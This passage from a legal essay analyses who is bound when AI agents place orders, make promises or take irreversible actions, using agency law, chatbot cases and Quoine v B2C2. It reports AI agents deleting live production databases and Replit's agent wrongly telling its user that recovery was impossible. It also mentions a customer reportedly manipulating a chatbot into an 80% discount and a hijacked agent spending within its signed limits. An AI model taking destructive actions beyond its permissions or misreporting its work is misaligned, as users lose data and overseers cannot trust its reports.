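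If an employee had placed the order, agency law would instead start with actual authority, which depends on how the employee reasonably understood the instruction. An employee in their first week who had never seen an earlier order might reasonably have thought the owner meant the large boxes. They would then have had actual authority to buy 10,000 pads, and the firm would have to pay. Someone who had ordered boxes of 100 every month for five years could hardly have thought so, and would have acted without actual authority. The supplier would then need to show apparent authority, or that the firm approved the purchase afterwards.

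A court could apply a similar test to software, without supposing that it has a mind, by asking what a reasonable buyer would have understood from the message and order history available to the AI agent. But under the rule that programs are tools, the court doesn't need this test, because the order counts as the firm's act whether or not the misreading was reasonable. A firm that replaces its human buyer with an AI agent therefore loses a possible defence. The loss may be small in practice, since a supplier who has dealt with the same buyer for years can often rely on apparent authority anyway.

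Approval after the event is called ratification. Under § 4.01 of the Restatement of Agency, ratification gives an act the same effect as if the actor had actual authority. The principal may ratify in words, or through conduct that reasonably implies consent, such as keeping and using the goods. The principal must know the important facts, and must accept the whole transaction or none of it. If the owner discovers the mistake, keeps 1,000 pads and sends back 9,000, the owner is proposing a new deal, which the supplier may refuse, rather than ratifying a smaller order.

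Automation makes it harder to tell whether a firm has ratified anything. If the AI agent records the delivery and another program pays the invoice, the firm has accepted and paid for 10,000 pads although no human there knows about them. If an employee had placed the order without authority, the firm could argue that it did not know enough to ratify it. But an AI agent's order is the firm's own act from the start, so there is strictly nothing to ratify. The owner's response still matters, because an owner who finds the mistake on Tuesday and keeps using the pads until Friday will have trouble arguing that the mistake should release the firm.

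The bicycle maker could have avoided most of this with a clearer instruction to buy 1,000 pads for no more than $2,500. The AI agent would have been less likely to misread it, and payment software that enforced the limit could have stopped the order. But the limit would not automatically bind a supplier who did not know about it.

### Europe, and terms that share the risk

The European Union has no general statute on how contracts form. Its Electronic Commerce Directive of 2000 requires member states to allow electronic contracts, but national law determines who is bound and on what terms.

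A German case shows how a court can apply an ordinary rule to a transaction handled by a program. A man booked flights online for himself and a companion he had not yet chosen, and typed "still unknown" in the fields for the second passenger's name. The airline's system confirmed the booking and collected both fares. In 2012, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that there was no contract for the second passenger. It reasoned that the person using a computer system, not the system itself, makes and receives the declarations. The court interpreted the booking as a human recipient could have understood it in good faith, and did not treat the way the software processed the words as decisive.

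This reasoning helps the bicycle maker only if something in the order would have alerted a human reader. "Ten boxes of 1,000" is a sensible order to a supplier that sells such boxes. Its meaning would be much less clear if a note beside the quantity read "same as last month".

Businesses can agree in advance how to handle surprises, without waiting for legislation or litigation. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) have drafted terms for this purpose in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*. They are working on a joint project of UNCITRAL and the European Law Institute, an association of European lawyers and academics. The institute's governing bodies have not yet approved the draft, which is dated 28 May 2026. Two firms could put the terms in a framework agreement that governs all their later orders, or an online marketplace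 could include them in its rules for users.

A contract cannot determine its own legal validity. Under the draft's third term, the parties instead promise not to challenge an action solely because no authorised human supervised the system. Under the fourth, each party bears the legal effects of what its own system does, and the parties then choose one of four ways to treat an unexpected outcome. If the order for 10,000 pads met the relevant test, the results would be as follows:

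| Option | Does the order bind the bicycle maker? | What must the bicycle maker do? |
|---|---|---|
| A | No | Nothing |
| B | Yes, unless the supplier agrees to release it | Object promptly |
| C | No, unless it decides to accept the order | Give prompt notice of either decision |
| D | No, but only if it objects in time | Give prompt notice, or the order stands |

Option A is hard on the supplier, which may pack and ship ten large boxes before it learns that it has no buyer. Option B gives the bicycle maker little more than a right to ask. Option C is rather like ratification, since the firm can keep a surprising order that turns out to be a bargain, but the draft does not specify what happens if the firm sends no notice. Option D does, and it probably suits two firms of similar size best, because the buyer can get out of the order and the supplier soon knows whether to ship.

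The parties also have to define an unexpected outcome, and the draft has three definitions. One compares the action with the limits and purposes in the contract. If the framework agreement capped automated orders at 5,000 pads, an order for 10,000 would be unexpected. Without a cap, it probably would not be, because the agreement is for buying brake pads.

Another version depends on what the parties could reasonably expect, given the nature of the system. Under this version, the more often AI agents are known to confuse units, the harder it is to call such a mistake unexpected.

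The remaining version compares the action with the settings or objectives that the user gave the system in accordance with the contract. The owner wanted 1,000 pads, so the order might qualify, but the supplier never saw the owner's message. Combined with option A, this definition could let a buyer use its own private records to get out of a contract. A supplier would be better off insisting on limits that both sides can read.

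These terms work only between firms that have signed them. They would not help the bicycle maker with a supplier that its AI agent found that morning, though a misunderstanding may be most likely with such a new supplier.

### The dispute over agency law

The argument over whether agency law fits software affects who is liable in the brake pad example. Under the tool rule, the bicycle maker is liable for every misreading. If courts applied the law of authority instead, the maker would sometimes not be liable, and the supplier would then have nobody to hold liable, as Chesterman objected.

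Kolt combines agency law with the economic theory of what goes wrong when one person acts for another. Some of these problems also arise with AI agents. The owner has less information than the agent about the steps it took, has to leave it some discretion, and cannot be sure that it will act in the owner's interests. The usual remedies are less suited to software. A firm can pay a human buyer a bonus or threaten dismissal, but Kolt doubts that such incentives will control an AI agent. He also doubts that people can monitor systems that work very fast and make decisions nobody can readily interpret. Desai and Riedl value agency law because it has long balanced a seller's wish to cancel a bad deal against the buyer's need to trust whoever quoted the price.

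Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, allocate responsibility similarly but through different reasoning. They describe AI programs as agents that create risks but have no intentions, so they argue that the law should hold the people and companies behind them to objective standards, such as reasonable care. In their view, replacing a human with an AI program should not lower anyone's duty of care. They are mainly concerned with harm rather than contracts, but contract law already judges offers and acceptances objectively, so their approach needs less adjustment there than in fields where liability depends on a guilty mind.

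All of this assumes that the deployer is in control, but the developer of the underlying model also influences what it does. Lee calls developers "shadow principals". The term has some merit, because if a developer trained its model to prefer certain shops, the bicycle maker's AI agent might choose a supplier for reasons that the bicycle maker never gave it and cannot see.

The developer's influence over the AI agent does not by itself entitle the supplier to bill the developer. The supplier dealt with the bicycle maker, sent it the pads and may not know which model the agent runs on. That influence matters more when the bicycle maker wants to recover its loss. Article 7 of the Model Law links the order to the user, and UNCITRAL notes that the user keeps any claim it has against the company that designed or operated the system.

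The choice between the tool rule and agency law matters less than it seems for deciding whether an order binds the firm. Both give the same answer if the AI agent stayed within its instructions, and usually also if the supplier had good reason to trust the order. They differ mainly when the agent exceeded its instructions and the supplier had no such reason. Even then, the law of mistake may release the firm under the tool rule. A deployer can safely plan on being bound by its AI agent's orders, without counting on being released.

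### The vending machine

None of these rules depends on how sophisticated the program is. A vending machine that takes card payments acts without human review, so it fits UETA's definition of an electronic agent as well as an AI agent does. Courts had reached much the same position for older machines. In the English case *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), which involved a car park's automatic ticket machine, Lord Denning observed that a customer may protest to such a machine but is still committed.

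UNCITRAL deliberately made the Model Law apply whether or not a system is autonomous. The drafters avoided the word "autonomous" because it might imply that a system has a will of its own, and they wanted to prevent separate legal regimes for contracts with and without human involvement. The binding-commitment criterion therefore identifies economic effect, not autonomy. A 20-year-old script that reorders cables whenever stock falls below 200 meets the criterion, and so does an AI agent that negotiates the price.

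This would make a definition of AI agents too broad. A registry of every program able to make a contract would fill up with ticket machines, subscription renewal systems and reordering scripts, most of which have caused little trouble for decades.

When deciding whether an action is economic, though, ignoring how autonomous the software is has advantages. A supplier who is owed $20,000 needs to know who will pay, and the answer should not depend on how the buyer's software is designed. Under a test based on autonomy, firms would have a reason to describe their systems as scripts whenever they regretted an order. Such a test would also be hard to apply, since many systems combine fixed rules with an AI model.

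Autonomy still matters, because the more terms the software chooses, the further a contract can be from anything the owner had in mind. The owner of a vending machine chose the goods and set the prices, so the owner has already considered every contract the machine can make. The reordering script chooses only when to order. The bicycle maker's AI agent may choose the supplier, the quantity, the price and the wording. Once a deployer knows that an action is binding, it can decide whether to require approval by asking how many of the terms the software chose and how much money is involved. A two-cent look-up under an account that the owner opened needs no approval, but a $20,000 order on terms that the AI agent negotiated probably does.

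The criterion also misses some economic actions. If the AI agent sends $5,000 to the wrong bank account, it makes no promise and accepts no offer, but the money is gone. If it gives a customer wrong advice about a brake repair, she may be hurt even though the firm never agreed to anything. A binding commitment is therefore enough to show that an AI agent has acted economically, but an agent can also act economically without making one. The $90 promised out of goodwill remains unclear, because its legal effect may depend on what the customer did after reading the message.

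## Judging what the other side may rely on

Suppose the bicycle maker owed nothing to the customer with the bent wheel, but its AI agent promised her $90 out of goodwill. If she only thanks the firm, it can probably still withdraw the promise. If she pays a mechanic $80 because she expects the money, she is worse off for having believed the message, and a court may make the firm compensate her even without finding a contract. The third criterion, reliance by a counterparty, covers cases like this.

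Courts usually decide whether a firm is responsible for a belief its software causes by asking whose conduct led the outsider to that belief, whether the belief was reasonable, and whether the outsider acted on it. Agency law has the most detailed rules on this, which cover outsiders who wrongly believe that someone has authority to act for a firm.

### Apparent authority and estoppel

Suppose a supplier that has never dealt with the bicycle maker receives a message from a program: "I buy for the bicycle maker and may spend up to $50,000." Under § 3.03 of the Restatement, apparent authority comes from what the supposed principal said or did, so a court would examine the bicycle maker's own conduct rather than rely on the message. The firm might have told the supplier to expect orders from the program, given the program an email address at the firm's domain, or paid for its earlier orders.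 If the firm did nothing like this, the supplier cannot rely on apparent authority. The Ninth Circuit's *4.6 Apparent Agency* (2025), a model jury instruction, says that apparent agency "can never arise solely from the acts of the alleged agent".

Without this rule, people could acquire power over somebody else's money just by claiming to have it. A fraudster's program can send that message as easily as the bicycle maker's can. Stern and Greenwood illustrate apparent authority with a bar manager who tells a drinks distributor that she may buy new products for the bar. Her word alone would not be enough. The distributor could better rely on the bar having made her its manager, since bar managers commonly order stock.

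Strictly, these rules apply to people, since a program cannot be a legal agent. But the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects that when a business puts an AI agent on its website, outsiders will argue that the agent had apparent authority, and it considers American law on this unsettled.

An AI agent's claim about its own authority adds little. If the bicycle maker's software sends the supplier a message about how much it may spend, the message counts as the firm's own under the rule that programs are tools. But the supplier first has to show that the software belonged to the firm, and the message cannot prove that. Once the supplier has proved it in some other way, the order itself already counts as the firm's act.

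The outsider's belief must also be reasonable. A customer who writes to a shop's official chat window can reasonably believe that the chat system is authorized to grant a $90 refund, but not to sell her the factory. Past dealings also matter. Under § 3.11, a legal agent's apparent authority can outlast its actual authority, and ends when the outsider can no longer reasonably believe that the agent still has actual authority. If the bicycle maker has ordered through a purchasing company for a year and dismisses it on Monday, a supplier who has not heard about the dismissal may still be able to enforce an order the company places on Tuesday.

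The Restatement does not require the outsider to have lost anything by believing in apparent authority, although the Ninth Circuit instruction does. Loss is essential to estoppel, the rule in § 2.05 for cases where the firm never indicated that anyone had authority. The outsider has to show three things:

1. They believed that the deal was on the firm's account.
2. The firm caused this belief intentionally or carelessly, or it knew that people held the belief and might act on it, and failed to take reasonable steps to correct them.
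3. The belief justifiably led them to change their position for the worse.

Suppose a former contractor's AI agent keeps ordering bicycle frames in the bicycle maker's name, for delivery to the contractor's own workshop. The owner sees the first order confirmations, assumes the supplier will notice the mistake, and deletes them. If the supplier then ships $6,000 of frames, the bicycle maker may be liable because the owner could have stopped the shipment with a phone call. Liability is less clear if the bicycle maker's own AI agent files the confirmations and no person reads them. The bicycle maker is liable for its silence only if it had notice, and § 2.05 does not address software that reads a firm's mail.

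Neither rule quite fits the goodwill refund, because the customer knows the chat window is the firm's and is mistaken only in thinking that the firm will honor what the software told her. To seek a remedy for that mistake, she needs a different claim, such as one for a careless false statement.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known decision on such a claim is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. The same day, Moffatt looked for a flight on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline did not accept such requests after travel.

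An employee told Moffatt by telephone that the reduced fare would be about 380 Canadian dollars each way. Moffatt bought tickets to Toronto and back for $794.98 and $845.38, and applied for the reduction within a week. The airline refused. One of its representatives later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and pointed out that the chatbot had linked to the right page.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, understood the airline to be suggesting, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. The separate-entity argument was Rivers's reading of a much vaguer one, though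 later accounts often attribute it to the airline.

Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, which is a claim for a careless false statement and needs no contract. Rivers found that all five of its elements were present:

- The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, because it was selling them a service.
- The chatbot's answer was wrong.
- The airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.
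- Moffatt reasonably relied on the answer, since customers have no reason to check one part of a website against another.
- Moffatt lost money, because they would not have flown at short notice at the full fare.

Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. The damages were the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the reduced fares would have cost, so the result was much the same as if the tribunal had enforced the chatbot's answer as a promise. But damages for misrepresentation are meant to put people where they would have been without the false statement, so they can differ from the value of what was promised. If a chatbot wrongly promises a customer a $500 credit and she spends $40 travelling to the shop to use it, she might recover only the $40.

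The decision settles little. The tribunal hears small claims of up to $5,000, as McKeen (2024) notes in *It Was My Chatbot, Not Me*. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline, which gave no evidence of how the chatbot worked. Air Canada also tried to rely on its tariff, the document containing its terms, but never produced the relevant part. Another airline might produce a clause saying that only the published fare rules count, and Rivers did not have to decide whether such a clause would work. Hedley (2024) called the ruling a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message he sent to a lawyers' mailing list five days after the decision.

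### Chatbot cases since then

Courts have mostly held companies responsible for what their chatbots say about the company's own business, in line with the title of PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies: You Own What Your Chatbot Says* (2026). But a Chinese court rejected a claim against the provider of a general-purpose chatbot.

In that case, a man named Liang asked the chatbot about university admissions. It gave him false information about a campus and insisted on it when he objected. It then told him he would receive 100,000 yuan ($14,400 by Sixth Tone's conversion) if the information was wrong, and suggested he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan.

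The court dismissed Liang's claim in December 2025, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), a note by two lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons. The software could not make a promise, because Chinese law does not recognise it as a person. The promise was not the provider's either, since nothing showed that the provider had set up the software to communicate one. Liang also could not reasonably have relied on the promise, because the output of such systems is so uncertain. The provider had displayed warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface, and Liang had suffered no actual harm. Neither side appealed.

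A German court reached nearly the opposite conclusion about what users expect. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued Aesthetify, a company offering cosmetic treatments, over the chatbot on its website. When asked whether the company's two directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, the chatbot said yes and offered an appointment. Both are doctors, but neither has that qualification. The company argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that its developer had trained it only on accurate material from the company.

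In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm held that false answers from a company's chatbot were the company's own commercial conduct, because the company had put the chatbot into operation and had enough influence over it. The fact that the company easily stopped the false answers after the complaint, with a new instruction and a word filter, helped to prove this influence. The court also rejected the argument that consumers know AI makes mistakes and check what it tells them. It thought that many people trust a computer's answer more because they see machines as less prone to error than humans, and that the company was unlikely to have installed a chatbot if its customers distrusted it.

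The two courts may disagree less than it seems. The Hangzhou provider offered a general question-answering service, while Aesthetify's chatbot gave potential patients information about Aesthetify's own doctors. The bicycle maker's refund message is much closer to the German case, so a general warning that AI can make mistakes may not protect the firm.

The German case, however, concerned unfair competition rather than a promise. The association won an injunction without having to show that any patient had believed the chatbot. The ruling is not final, because the court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

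The Hamm court also left open what happens when a user provokes a false answer with slanted questions. Hinojosa, in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, discusses a possible example from a February 2026 Reddit post. A customer of a small British business reportedly spent an hour persuading its chatbot to offer ever larger discounts. The chatbot eventually produced a coupon code for 80% off, and the customer ordered goods worth more than £8,000. The business cancelled the order and refunded the deposit. No court has ruled on the story, and nobody seems to have confirmed it.

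Hinojosa argues that apparent authority should bind businesses to their chatbots' promises, because businesses choose the software and can supervise it, while customers can't tell which promises somebody has authorised. She doesn't think a standard disclaimer should release a business from those promises. Her argument is persuasive when a customer asks a simple question and gets a plausible answer. It is weaker when a customer has spent an hour pressing a chatbot until it agreed, because that customer has good reason to suspect that no person at the business would have done the same.

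There was apparently no comparable American decision by June 2026, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). A California law, AB 316, has applied since January 2026. It prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but they may still dispute causation, foreseeability or their share of the fault.

DLA Piper thinks the Canadian and German cases may show courts moving, in effect, towards strict liability for chatbots on companies' own websites, which would make companies liable even if they had been careful. That goes further than Moffatt, where liability depended on carelessness. But the tribunal inferred the carelessness from very little, and a firm that could show how it had tested its chatbot would be in a better position than Air Canada.

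### Errors that the other side should have noticed

Customers like Moffatt had no reason to doubt what they read. Businesses are more likely to argue over an offer that was obviously too good to be true. Article 8 of the Model Law on Automated Contracting is for such cases. Under it, the other party to a contract may not rely on an automated action if both of these conditions hold:

- The party to whom the law attributes the action could not reasonably have expected it.
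- The other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the first party did not expect it.

Article 8 therefore does not protect a firm that should have expected the error. If the bicycle maker's AI agent misquoted prices last week and the firm left it running, a buyer may be able to rely on this week's wrong price even if the buyer recognises the mistake. The firm could still turn to the ordinary law of mistake, which the article leaves in place. UNCITRAL also lets the parties to a contract agree on a different rule.

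#### Quoine v. B2C2

The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) shows how the ordinary law of mistake can apply when two programs trade. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and supplied most of its standing offers through a program that took its prices from other markets. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but did not update the program, so it stopped placing new offers to trade ether and bitcoin.

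By 19 April few offers remained. The exchange's software calculated from these that two traders who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay it, so it began buying ether for them at the best price available. B2C2, a trading firm, was selling through a program that based its prices on the other offers on the exchange. One of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had written in a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether in case there were too few offers to use. In 13 trades, the two traders bought about 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoin, which would have cost about 12 bitcoin at the market price of about 0.04 bitcoin per ether.

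Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued, because the exchange's terms made completed orders irreversible. Quoine's main defence was that the two traders had bought by mistake and that B2C2 should have known it.

Four of the five judges rejected this defence. In their view, the traders had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly. That was a mistake about the circumstances of the contracts, but the common law doctrine Quoine relied on requires a mistake about a term. Even if there had been such a mistake, B2C2 did not know of it. Its program was deterministic, meaning that it always produced the same output from the same input, so the majority looked for knowledge in the mind of the programmer, Boonen. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone mistaken would ever accept the fallback price, and whether he was trying to exploit that. They accepted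 that he mainly wanted to keep the program running and protect B2C2 in unusual conditions.

Quoine wanted the court to imagine the parties meeting on a trading floor just before the deal. The majority thought this artificial, because the parties had chosen to trade through algorithms and had not bargained for a last look at the terms.

Jonathan Mance, dissenting, wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". He would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. Boonen had effectively answered that question the next morning, when he sent Quoine an email with the subject "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Mance would have cancelled the trades because B2C2 could return the money without harming itself or anyone else.

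The majority's test is difficult to apply to AI agents. Boonen chose the number 10, but nobody chooses the individual prices that an AI agent accepts. A court that looks only at what the deployer had in mind beforehand will rarely find that the deployer knew of a mistake. The legal scholars Low and Mik, whom the court quotes, warned of a similar problem with ordinary algorithms. A party that does not know a contract exists cannot know that the other side made it by mistake, so automation could prevent the doctrine from applying to that party. The majority answered that knowledge gained at any time up to the moment of the contract counts, so somebody who discovers the error and leaves the program running to profit from it cannot keep the gain.

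#### A bicycle for the price of a bell

Suppose the bicycle maker's AI agent confuses two lines of a price list and offers a dealer 40 bicycles at $9 each, the price of a bell, instead of $900. The dealer's program accepts any offer of these bicycles below $700 each. This creates a contract for $360 instead of $36,000, and nobody at either firm looks at it until the next morning.

Under Article 8, the bicycle maker would first have to show that it could not reasonably have expected such a price. This should be possible if the AI agent had quoted prices correctly for a year. Nobody at the dealer saw the price, though anyone who had would have known it was a mistake. A court could still decide that the dealer should have known, because a firm that lets a program buy bicycles ought to have it flag absurdly low prices.

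Under the majority's approach in Quoine, a court would ask why the dealer set the program to accept anything below $700. The dealer would probably keep the bicycles if it only wanted cheap stock, but probably not if it had designed the program to look for pricing errors. The bicycle maker has one advantage over Quoine, because its mistake was about the price itself, which is a term of the contract.

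The result depends on how strange the price was and whether anybody noticed:

| What happened | Article 8 | Majority in Quoine | Mance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The price was $630 and nobody looked | The dealer may rely on it, since it could be a sale price | The contract stands | The contract stands |
| The price was $9 and nobody looked | The dealer probably may not rely on it | The contract stands unless the dealer set out to exploit errors | A court can cancel the contract |
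| The price was $9, and the dealer's manager saw it and let the program buy | The dealer may not rely on it | The contract is probably void | A court can cancel the contract |

A firm cannot count on any of these rules to protect it from a moderate error. An offer of 40 bicycles at $630 would lose the bicycle maker $10,800 in revenue, and the dealer would have done nothing wrong. A minimum price in the sales software would be better protection.

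### Signed payment mandates

A merchant that sells to a customer's AI agent has the opposite problem, because the customer may later deny having approved the purchase. The AI agent's word is poor evidence, so several companies are trying to give merchants a statement from the customer. Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses signed mandates for this purpose, and card networks have their own schemes for purchases by AI agents. In general, a signed mandate works like this:

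1. The customer approves a set of limits, such as "brake cables, no more than $2,500, before 30 June".
2. The customer's device signs this text with a secret digital key.
3. The AI agent sends the signed text to the merchant along with the order.
4. The merchant uses a matching public key to check which key signed the text and that nobody has changed it since, then compares the order with the limits.

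The European Union is preparing something similar under its digital identity rules, eIDAS 2. *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?* (Rida, 2025) explains that an official digital wallet could hold a statement such as "X may purchase up to €100 on behalf of Y", which a merchant could verify. How common this becomes will depend on detailed rules that the EU is still introducing.

A mandate helps establish apparent authority because it comes from the principal. If the bicycle maker has signed a limit of $2,500, a supplier can point to the signed limit as its reason for believing that a $2,000 order is authorized. The mandate also protects the bicycle maker, because a supplier that has read the limit cannot reasonably believe that a $20,000 order is authorized. A public register of the AI agent's permissions could serve the same purpose.

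But a valid signature doesn't prove that the customer wanted that purchase. *Contracting By Agent* (Patel, 2026) separates several questions that a single payment approval can seem to answer. A linked account or an approved device shows that somebody's credentials were used, but not that the customer intended the deal, that their instructions covered this seller or a substitute product, or that they accepted the seller's terms.

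Suppose the bicycle maker's mandate allows brake cables up to $2,500, and the AI agent buys $2,400 worth that are too short for the maker's bicycles. The purchase is within the limits, so the mandate helps the supplier, even though the maker can't use the cables. An attacker who hijacks the agent could also spend within those limits, and the signature would still be valid.

The seller's terms may cause more disputes than the price. In Patel's example, a household's AI agent buys a suitable replacement product, but the terms turn the purchase into a recurring subscription. The mandate might prove that the customer approved the first payment but not that they agreed to the later ones. Courts have rarely struck down standard online terms, partly because the customer had a chance to read them. Patel thinks customers will have a stronger argument when only their AI agent saw the seller's page,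 though he expects courts to remain reluctant to strike the terms down.

He advises companies to keep the exact terms that applied at purchase, and to log separately what the user instructed, what the software inferred, what the merchant presented and what the AI agent accepted. This log would let the bicycle maker show whether somebody had specified the cable length or the AI agent had guessed it.

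### Using reliance to sort actions in advance

This criterion is valuable because it covers harmful statements that commit nobody to anything, such as the wrong advice about a brake repair. An AI agent that tells a supplier, "We will probably need 500 more cables in May," has ordered nothing, but the supplier may turn away another buyer as a result.

Whether a recipient actually relied on a message is a difficult test for a deployer to apply beforehand, because the answer depends on what the recipient knows and does. For example, a bicycle maker's AI agent might send the same wrong delivery date to two dealers. One has heard from a friend at the factory that production is late and ignores the message. The other relies on it and rents a shop for the launch.

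When the recipient is another program, it is unclear whether anybody relies on anything. The dealer's purchasing software in the bell example had no beliefs about the $9 price, and its manager was asleep. This problem divided the judges in Quoine.

A deployer can avoid some of these difficulties by asking whether a sensible person in the recipient's position would likely act on the message, and how much they could lose if it is wrong. This test would cover refund promises, prices, delivery dates, statements of company policy and safety advice, but not an acknowledgement that a complaint has arrived.

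Even in this form, the test can include mere publication. If the AI agent writes an article about brake maintenance for the bicycle maker's website, thousands of strangers may follow it. The article could do more damage than a wrong refund message, but most people would call it publishing, not trade. The firm should have somebody check it for safety, but it need not treat every web page as a transaction. A statement to a particular customer about their own purchase, or one that invites people to buy, is a better sign of economic action.

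The criterion also misses people who are harmed by statements they don't believe. *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Regional Court of Munich held Google liable for AI summaries that falsely linked two publishers to scams and subscription traps. Readers might have believed the summaries, but the harmed publishers did not. Similarly, if the bicycle maker's AI agent falsely tells a dealer that a rival's frames crack, the rival may lose the sale without seeing the message.

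The goodwill refund should therefore count as an economic action when the AI agent sends the message promising it, since the firm cannot know whether the customer will wait for the money or pay a mechanic that afternoon. If the firm corrects the message before she acts on it, she may have no claim. A correction does not help with the $5,000 that the AI agent sent to the wrong bank account, where nobody relied on anything and the firm needs the money back.

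## Judging whether the action can be undone

The bicycle maker may never get back the $5,000 that its AI agent sent to the wrong bank account. The bank may have no way to reverse the transfer. The recipient may have a right to keep the money, perhaps because the bicycle maker already owed them that amount on an old invoice. Or the recipient may be obliged to return it but have moved abroad, so that suing would cost more than $5,000.

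These obstacles correspond to three kinds of irreversibility. An action is technically irreversible if nobody can restore the earlier position, as when software deletes the only copy of a file. It is legally irreversible if somebody could restore that position but is free to refuse, as when a supplier may refuse to take back unwanted cables. It is practically irreversible if undoing it costs more than it returns. For example, a customer might have to pay $15 in postage to return a bell for a $12 refund.

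An action can be reversible in one sense but not in another. For example, Quoine was technically able to cancel B2C2's trades but had no legal right to do so.

### Deleted databases

An AI agent can do lasting damage without dealing with anyone outside. In the summer of 2026, a developer reworking a personal website gave Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 direct access to the live database and let it run commands. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) explains what went wrong. The agent used Prisma, a tool for managing a database's structure. One Prisma command needs a scratch database, which it empties before use, and the agent gave that command the address of the live database.

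Prisma emptied all 22 tables and began to rebuild them from outdated instructions. User accounts, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools disappeared. The developer restored much of this, but not all, from backups and other sources. The AI agent had made no promise and paid nobody, but the site's users lost their reviews. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes a more internal case, in which months of a production company's own work reportedly vanished from its server.

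Better-known deletions by AI agents turned out to be reversible. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) describes three, one involving the coding platform Replit, one at DataTalks.Club and one at PocketOS. Each time, the data was recovered from a copy that the agent couldn't reach.

At the time, nobody could be sure that the data could be recovered. Replit's AI agent told the user, Jason Lemkin, that restoring it would not work, but he recovered it anyway, according to Fortune (2025). Tom's Hardware reported that PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway, at first indicated that it could not recover the data, then did so within days and applied its 48-hour delay on deletions more broadly. Meanwhile, other businesses were at risk. PocketOS makes software for car rental companies, and its founder, Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production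 Data. It Confessed in Writing* that some of them could not operate without it.

Whether a deletion is permanent also depends on the database software. Kaya and colleagues gave small AI models tasks with hidden hazards, such as a vague request to clean up test data, and then tried to restore whatever the models destroyed. With default settings, the models caused no permanent loss of protected records in 432 trials on Cassandra, which saves a copy of a table before emptying or deleting it. On MySQL and SQLite, 15% of trials ended in permanent loss.

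These differences partly reflect the design of the experiment. In more than half of the trials where data was lost, the models had destroyed only a backup copy of the orders table, and the researchers had cleared the change log that might have restored MySQL's data. But in a separate test of scripted mistakes on four systems, the minimum backup that the vendors recommend undid every loss of protected records. Whether a command does permanent damage can therefore depend on the backups and logs a firm set up beforehand.

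### Orders with a right to cancel

A contract can be binding and still be easy to undo. Suppose a shopper in France asks her AI agent to buy a bicycle from the maker's website, and it picks a frame that is too small. The EU's Consumer Rights Directive of 2011 lets consumers withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days of receiving the goods, without giving a reason. The seller must refund the price and the standard delivery charge. The shopper normally pays to send the bicycle back, and her refund may be reduced if she used it more than was necessary to check it.

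Exceptions to the directive's right of withdrawal include goods made to the customer's specifications, perishable food, and hotel bookings for particular dates. If the AI agent ticks a box for a custom paint colour, the shopper may lose that right. A deployer that watches only the price would not notice, because the paint might add just €40 to a €900 order.

The right also does not protect businesses. If the bicycle maker's AI agent orders the wrong cables, the firm can return them only if the supplier agrees, the contract allows it, or some other rule releases the firm. When the bicycle maker sells to the French shopper, only she can withdraw, so the sale is reversible for her but not for the firm.

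On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act that includes an article on consumer contracts made by AI agents. According to the payment-dispute company Chargeflow, it would require disclosure of conflicts of interest and settings that let consumers control the agents. The European Parliament and the member states have not yet approved it.

### Errors made with the seller's software

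American law has no comparable general right to return online purchases, but § 10 of UETA lets people escape some mistakes. Suppose a customer orders bells through the bicycle maker's sales chat and types "11" instead of "1". She may avoid the effect of her error if the software gave her no opportunity to prevent or correct it. When she learns of the mistake, she must also:

1. tell the firm promptly about the error and that she did not intend to be bound;
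2. take reasonable steps to return the bells, following the firm's reasonable instructions, or destroy them if the firm asks;
3. not have used the bells or gained any benefit from them.

The last condition rules out many purchases of information. A customer who mistakenly buys a repair manual can send the file back, but she has already had access to it. The drafters' comments treat that access as a benefit, so she cannot undo the purchase under this rule.

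The bicycle maker can prevent these claims by showing the order to the customer and asking her to confirm it. It cannot avoid them through its terms of sale, because Arizona Legislature's *44-7010. Effect of change or error*, like the model text, bars the parties from varying the rule by agreement.

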